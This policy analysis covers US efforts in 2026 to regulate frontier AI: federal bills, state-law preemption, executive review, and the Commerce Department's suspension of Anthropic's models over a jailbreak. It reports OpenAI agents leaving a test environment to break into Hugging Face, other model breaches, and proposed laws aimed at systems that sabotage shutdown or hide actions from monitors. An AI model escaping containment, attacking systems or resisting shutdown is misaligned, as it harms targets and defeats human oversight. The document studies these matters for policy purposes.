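The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover every developer that has trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. They would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A loss of control would count as such an incident even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which California's law did not cover, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

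A developer would count as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover many well-funded start-ups that fall below California's revenue threshold. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, as in California, but the new Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for its contents.

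The strictest checks would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor that the government licenses. The assessor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, including for models it uses only internally. This would be a significant improvement on California, which checks at most whether a company has kept its own promises.

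The standard for adequacy is permissive. A model passes if its benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and sees a 1 percent chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model could pass. The Under Secretary's regulations might add stricter tests, but the statute itself would allow a sufficiently useful model to pass despite a substantial chance of disaster.

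Under Section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of harm on the scale defined in California's law, from causes such as weapons or loss of control. The definition doesn't require harm to have occurred, so if an assessor found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the Secretary could arguably act before anyone had tried.

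The process would run as follows:

1. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, if necessary without warning the company first. It takes effect immediately and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
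4. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.
5. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order normally stays in force during the case.

A first round of orders could therefore stop a model for about four and a half months. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Orders would also cover modified versions of the model, so a company could not evade an order by slightly retraining the model.

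This power is much stronger than anything in Biden's order or the three state laws. But the bill says only that the Secretary "may" use it, so a Secretary who feared losing ground to China could do nothing even if an assessor reported an imminent danger. The bill would also make section 8 the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised orders, but it would also prevent any other agency from acting if Commerce refused.

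### What states would lose

The introduced bill's preemption is narrower than the draft's. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas the table lists. States would keep general laws, rules on how people use AI, protections for children and rules for their own purchases.

Despite the word "new", the clause also applies to existing state laws, because it stops states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets.

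The bill would displace state rules for more models than it regulates. Its federal duties apply only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, while its preemption clause refers to AI models in general. The developer of a specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations would have no federal duties under the bill, and a state could not require that developer to report catastrophic-risk tests. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so this gap could grow as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing.

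The ban on state rules would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but companies would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, New York and Illinois could not enforce the core of their acts, which take effect the next day, and the federal frameworks would not be due until the end of 2027.

Section 9, read literally, might still let a state forbid the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have done, because a release ban is not a duty to disclose, undergo an audit or report an incident. But the state could not demand the test results that would show the model was dangerous.

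### The case for one national rule

The best argument for a single national rule is that a developer trains one frontier model and offers it everywhere, so the strictest large state effectively decides for the whole country, including people who have no vote there. The risks also cross state lines. If a model helps someone release a pathogen in Ohio, it hardly matters that the developer complied with California law. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks of this kind.

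The federal government is also better equipped than the states for frontier safety. It has classified information about weapons and foreign attackers, and CAISI already works with the leading developers. A federal suspension would apply in all fifty states.

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, says differing state definitions and requirements burden small companies most and could drive some services out of particular states. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Erin Houchin, a Republican congresswoman who backed the draft, told MeriTalk that the United States should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty sets of laws (*House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

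CCIA estimates that preemption would gain the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which CCIA assumed. The estimate is weak evidence for preempting frontier laws, which apply to a handful of rich companies and are already similar to one another. The cost argument is much stronger for preempting the many state laws that affect ordinary businesses.

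### The case for letting states go further

In the United States, only states have enacted binding frontier safety rules. If Congress had passed the moratorium in 2025, California could not have enforced its law in 2026, and no federal duties would have replaced it. This gives people good reason to ask for working federal rules before they give up the state ones.

States can also respond faster. Fiefia calls them "laboratories of democracy" whose results Congress can copy, and much of the FRONTIER Act does come from state laws. He objected to the draft's three years of preemption because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies even more to the introduced bill, which sets no time limit.

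Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that preemption would turn today's floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. A ceiling is most dangerous when the federal government loses interest. If a future Under Secretary licensed lenient assessors, California could not respond by strengthening its audits. The Secretary of Commerce could also leave the emergency power unused. A change of president matters less when all fifty states can act.

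Courts could also use the draft's preemption clause to strike down state measures. In June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that technology companies would "weaponize" the clause for this purpose. This is plausible because the line between developing and using AI is vague. For example, a state rule that a children's chatbot must not encourage self-harm regulates a product, but the company may have to change its training to comply.

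These arguments support a national rule for catastrophic risk, provided that it is strong and already in effect when state duties end. Neither argument for uniformity, the cost or the national market, requires Congress to stop states from acting where federal law imposes no duties.

### Trahan's revision and the end of the session

On 19 November, after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan released an outline that replaced the ceiling with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

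A federal floor would answer Carson's main objection, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. A 72-hour deadline for incident reports would clearly replace California's 15-day one. Illinois's audits would be harder to compare with the federal ones if each were stricter in some respects. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was unclear whether the courts or the Commerce Department would decide.

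A floor would also give companies less reason to support the bill, because they would still have to follow stricter state laws. But the Democrats who will control the House are unlikely to offer a ceiling. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their leadership in November, has said he would reject one and is drafting his own bill with a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

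Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December on a combined package. The original version of the bill had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but had not reached the House floor by the start of December. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

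This year's defence bill does not appear to offer another route, as there is no sign of a preemption clause in it. According to Lau and colleagues, the main AI dispute over the bill concerns limits on selling advanced chips to China. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia and Butler did not expect Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive.

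## The Trump administration's return to frontier model oversight in 2026

While Congress argued about preemption, the White House began to oversee frontier models under powers it already had. This was surprising because the administration had cancelled Biden's compulsory reports on its first day. Between April and October 2026, it asked developers to hand over models before release, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and signed a voluntary accord with six companies.

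| Measure | Date | What it meant for developers | Could it hold back a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with CAISI | May 2026 | Five developers give the government access before release | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Developers may offer their most capable models for up to 30 days of review | No |
| Commerce Department letter to Anthropic | 12 June 2026, withdrawn 30 June | Anthropic needs a licence before any foreign national uses two of its models | Yes |
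| Request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | OpenAI limits the model to vetted partners | Only if OpenAI agrees |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Six companies promise internal controls and outside audits | No |

### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Anthropic at first gave the model only to a small group of large technology and Wall Street companies, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

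The discovery put the administration in an awkward position. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. But officials wanted to use Mythos to test federal networks for weaknesses. On 17 April Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*.

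Earlier warnings had failed to persuade officials. Mythos probably succeeded because officials could verify the software flaws it found, whereas a forecast that people will lose control of AI systems is much harder to test. The flaws also threatened the government's own computers.

The first result was more testing. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI their models before public release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware). CAISI had already completed more than 40 assessments.

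CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it. He presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware reports that its main work stayed largely the same after the change, and that it continued to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It was renamed CAISSI later in 2026.

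The institute's weak legal position matters more than its name. In May it still had no permanent basis in statute, so a Commerce Secretary could easily rename or redirect it. Its staff were also vulnerable to politics. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as director after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic.

### From a mandatory draft to a voluntary order

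An early draft of the administration's order would have made review before release compulsory. The version Trump was due to sign in May made review voluntary but gave the government 90 days with each model. He cancelled the signing at the last minute after several technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, reportedly objected to him in person. Trump told reporters he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Roll Call (2026).

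Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June with a maximum review of 30 days. Pompilio (2026) reports in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the final text is nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. The shorter review may therefore have been the main late concession. It was valuable to developers because a 90-day wait would have taken up much of a model's commercial life.

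Section 3, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how the review works:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and cyber defence, and other agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
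3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as banks or power companies.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen their defences.

Under the text, the government could get a model 30 days before its release to trusted partners, though many reports say 30 days before public release. If a developer gave banks a model in October and released it to the public in November, the government could have it from September.

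If the NSA found in those weeks that the model could break into the software that controls a power grid, the government could warn the power companies and ask the developer to delay the release. The order would not give it the authority to require a delay, because section 3 says that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments. This is true of models already on sale, which the agency can test like any other customer. But the NSA needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, because the order gives it no power to demand access.

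The order is also narrow. It would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Biden's order had required companies to report their test results on biological weapons, but not to provide the models themselves. The Congressional Research Service says the review could miss risks if major developers refuse to take part or if 30 days is too short. It also warns that a government store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

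### A framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They finalised it in August, but by 10 September the White House had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose testers lost access to new American models in September.

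Secrecy makes sense for the tests, since publishing them could help attackers and let developers train a model to look harmless. It is harder to defend keeping the procedure secret, because disclosing how long a review lasts, who decides, and how a company can challenge the result would not help attackers.

### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government stopped a new Anthropic model through a separate directive. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny both versions to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees and those living in the United States.

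Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not give specific details of the security concern.

The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

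Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. It later said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published the evidence it relied on.

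The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier models, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Was using a chatbot an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a procedure in export control law for notifying a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but never before to control access to an AI model.

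Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions the letter cites. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as China and Russia. It fits poorly because the letter also barred people such as British nurses and Canadian accountants, and did not specify which military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. The other is a clause of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security.

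Even if the department could control these models, it is doubtful that using one counts as an export. The law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic would probably be making such a release if it gave a French engineer the model's weights, but an engineer who only typed a question and read the answer would see neither the weights nor the code. The department has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

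The department could reply that remote access might leak the technology itself, because a user can send a model a huge number of questions and train a rival on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the same regulations do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can reconstruct its source code with a lot of work. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that some answers may themselves be controlled technology because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

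Anthropic complied with the directive within hours and negotiated instead of suing. Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. An "is informed" letter with a doubtful legal basis still stopped a frontier model, because Anthropic had to obey at once and a court would have taken much longer to rule.

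### How the suspension ended

On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was back online the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which makes the original emergency look less serious.

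Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its agreement to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing and a large amount of computing power.

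In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without needing a letter, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* warned that companies might find the voluntary review close to compulsory in practice. After June, the companies knew what could happen to a developer that refused a request. Anthropic had another reason to cooperate because it was preparing to go public, and investors would not want to buy shares in a company whose products the government might switch off.

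Export controls are still a poor substitute for a safety law. They restrict transfers to foreigners, so a company that could verify nationality might have kept serving every American, including American criminals. They barely address training or a model that escapes its developer's control. The R Street Institute, a free-market research group, argues that such controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The June directive is a partial counterexample, since Anthropic's own servers were a very effective chokepoint. But the objection holds for open-weight models, because the government cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

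### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn the administration returned to voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. No authority can enforce the audits in the accord, whereas Illinois will require outside audits by law from 2028.

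On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications wherever the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. The order also calls for a proposed federal definition of the term. The new vocabulary gives no one power over a model, though a definition could matter later if Congress or an agency attached duties to it.

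On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to Trump and Wiles and has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027. Its charter requires it to review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and to suggest stronger responses "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. That wording suggests more use of powers like export controls rather than a new statute.

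Clayton had already rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and said that existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with harm from AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he promised to promote the technology and its safety together, as the country had done with aviation and as he had done with investment and investor protection as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

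These comparisons support stricter rules than he seems to want. Federal regulators must certify the design of an airliner before it carries passengers, and a company must normally register its shares before selling them to the public. Both requirements come from statutes, and nothing similar applies to a frontier model.

### Changed evidence or wider discretion?

The return to oversight can be read as a sensible response to new evidence. Officials met Amodei within weeks of Mythos and agreed on the new testing arrangements the following month. Executive Order 14409 covers the capability that Mythos had demonstrated and almost nothing else. The administration also dropped mandatory review and cut the review period by two thirds, which it probably would not have done if it were looking for a pretext to control AI companies.

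A less favourable reading is that officials replaced Biden's published rules with their own discretion. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, worried about the government's say in who gets early access to models. He said the order could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. His warning soon became more credible when the June directive applied to Anthropic, the one leading developer that the administration was openly fighting. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

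This does not prove the motive was revenge. Officials also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. Kahn reports that Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that a company that keeps presenting its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

The security case for acting quickly is strong. Attackers can use a jailbreak within hours of it becoming known. A public consultation takes months, and a hearing in open court might reveal the technique. An official who believed Fable 5 had become a cyber weapon could not responsibly have waited.

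The need for speed justifies only the first few days of the restrictions. It does not explain why the letter gave Anthropic no specific reasons, set no published standard for restoring access to the models, and covered every foreigner. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act would be just as fast, but with the safeguards the letter lacked.

The two readings are compatible. The administration probably wanted oversight again because of new evidence, and it relied on requests, secret procedures and an export power meant for other purposes because it disliked regulation. These methods can stop a dangerous model, as they may have done in June, but only if the officials in charge want to use them. A developer on good terms with the White House could reasonably expect more patience than Anthropic received, even if its model were more dangerous.

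## Whether AI incidents restore the will to regulate

Claude Mythos Preview led the White House to resume oversight of frontier AI in the spring of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and by November AI was a major issue in a national election. Yet as of 4 December, Congress appears to have passed no law imposing a safety duty on frontier developers. Political scientists have long studied why only some disasters lead to laws, and their theories help in judging whether the 2026 incidents eventually will.

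### How a shock can lead to a law

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland describes a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He argues that such events push a problem up the agenda and strengthen groups that already wanted change, because their opponents can no longer keep the subject quiet. He expects more attention and pressure after such an event, but not always a new law, and he expects less change where no organised group takes up the issue.

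John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argues that problems, policy proposals and politics develop mostly independently, and that major change becomes possible when all three come together. Kingdon calls such an opportunity a policy window and expects it to close quickly. An accident can supply the problem, but his theory predicts a law mainly where a workable proposal already exists and both the public mood and the people in office favour it.

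In a 1972 essay on environmental policy, *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem fades. People become alarmed about a newly discovered problem and believe that society can solve it, then realise how much a solution would cost and gradually lose interest. They are more likely to lose interest when most of them do not suffer from the problem themselves. Downs adds that the agencies and programmes a government creates when interest is highest usually outlast that interest, which is a good reason to legislate early.

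### Thalidomide and the financial crisis

Thalidomide, a sedative sold in many countries from the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug. The Washington Post published her story on 15 July 1962. President Kennedy signed a new drug law 87 days later, on 10 October.

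Congress could act so fast because it had a bill ready. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959 and had introduced his bill in 1961, mainly to bring down prices. The thalidomide disaster revived the bill, though Congress dropped his proposals on patents. The law required companies to prove that a new drug worked and to wait for FDA approval before selling it. Previously, a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA didn't object in time. No American regulator has this power of approval over frontier AI models.

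Congress took much longer to pass a law after the financial crisis. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, and President Obama signed the Dodd–Frank Act 22 months later, on 21 July 2010. The act set stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In May 2018, when bank failures were no longer a pressing worry for most voters, President Trump signed a law that raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Most of Dodd–Frank survived, as Downs would have expected, but mid-sized banks escaped some of its rules. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review found that looser standards after 2018 had impeded supervision of the bank.

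Kennedy and Obama both had majorities of their own party in Congress. Divided government makes passing a law harder but not impossible. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. In August 1990, after more than a decade of argument over who should pay for spills, a Democratic Congress and a Republican president enacted the Oil Pollution Act.

### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when its agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Hugging Face first announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The agent turned out to combine one of OpenAI's GPT models with an unreleased OpenAI model.

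Other cases followed or became known later, including the breaches by Anthropic's models, Meta's incident, the takeover of a German website in May, and access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

The Hugging Face attack fits most of Birkland's description. It was sudden and possibly the first of its kind, and it suggested that much worse could happen. But it injured nobody, so there were no injured victims or families to lobby Congress. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded by calling for safety work in the open and "broad access to AI for every defender", according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Most supporters of regulation wanted almost the opposite of wider access.

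### From July to the election

Congress responded on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role, when Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would require companies to keep the ability to cut off users, reduce a system's computing power, disable particular capabilities or shut the system down. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, also includes a suspension power.

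A system that sabotaged an instruction to shut down or hid its actions from monitors could trigger an order. So could unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, a threshold far below California's for a catastrophe. If an agent working in hospitals began ignoring its operators, officials might first order its access to patient systems cut, and order a shutdown only if that failed. The developer would carry out the order itself, and defying it would cost up to $20 million a day.

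The bill would probably not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve a system the company offers to others. The July attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

There are other gaps. An operator would be covered only if it had earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A new model has earned nothing, so its operator would be exempt unless officials counted the model as a version of an older one. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, which is a long time if the report is how the officials who can order an emergency shutdown learn of it.

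The strongest pressure on the Senate came about seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, partly because the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". On 14 September AI shares fell worldwide after leaders of several large AI companies called for slower development, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The breach had made these warnings credible, but senators seem to have responded at least as much to the insiders as to the breach.

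By then John Thune, the Senate's Republican majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill within a week. It would have created a duty of care, requiring developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models (Reuters, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*).

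If officials suspected that a new model could help someone design a biological weapon, the Commerce Secretary could ask the developer to prove it had taken reasonable precautions, and could send government auditors to test the model. If officials were not satisfied, they could try to block the release, and the developer could challenge that in federal court. These powers would have given the whole country something like the core of California's vetoed SB 1047, with better access to evidence. In return, states would have lost the right to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

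The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". On 11 September, Gold was already reporting disagreements over how far to go. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz told them that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. No agreed bill appears to have emerged by the start of December.

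Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a much stricter law on 23 September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban any system that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on the most powerful systems until a new federal department had hired its staff and written safety rules. After that, no company could release an advanced model without federal approval, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

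Requiring approval before release would do for AI what the 1962 law did for drugs. But the definition of superintelligence would be hard to apply. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* observes that computers have surpassed people at some tasks for decades, and that regulators would have to decide when a system had surpassed them at enough tasks to qualify.

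| Proposal | Could it stop a model? | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, after a covered incident | In a House committee on 26 November |
| Senate proposal from Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Yes, before release, with a right to go to court | Talks stalled in late September |
| AI Emergency Button Act, from Republican John Kennedy | Developers would have to build in a way to shut systems down | The Senate blocked it in September |
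| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, through a ban, a pause and approval before release | Sanders plans to revive it in January |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | No; NIST would write standards for tracking and controlling agents | Not passed |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | No; victims of hacking by agents could sue | Not passed |

Lawmakers also had little time to act while concern was high. The House left Washington in mid-September, cancelling nearly two weeks of votes, and leaders expected both chambers to stay away throughout October, according to Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026). Members were away because of the election, which had also made them attentive to AI.

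### What moved the voters

On 3 November Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, said that in his group's poll 81 percent of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety.

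These figures are weak evidence of a mandate for frontier regulation. The exit poll combined AI and data centres, so voters who fear that agents will escape human control would give the same answer as voters who dislike a nearby data centre. "AI safety" can also mean many things, including protecting children from chatbots.

Most of the other evidence suggests that everyday concerns mattered more. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, rising electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own communities. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict them. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*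 (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all taken a hard line on data centres.

AI may not have decided the 2026 midterms. CBS News (2026) analyzed the national exit polls and called the vote a referendum on Trump, and voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats. Still, Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that political groups that had spent heavily against AI regulation struggled to turn their money into victories. Members of Congress may now fear the industry less as a result.

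Congress has also made more progress on data centres than on dangerous models. In September the House voted 417–3 for a bill on who pays for the electricity infrastructure that data centres need. The bill failed in the Senate with 57 votes in favour and 43 against, three short of the 60 it needed, because most Democrats objected that it only required state regulators to consider a new standard. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to take up a broader bill that includes protections for electricity customers. None of the bills in the table above has come as close to becoming law.

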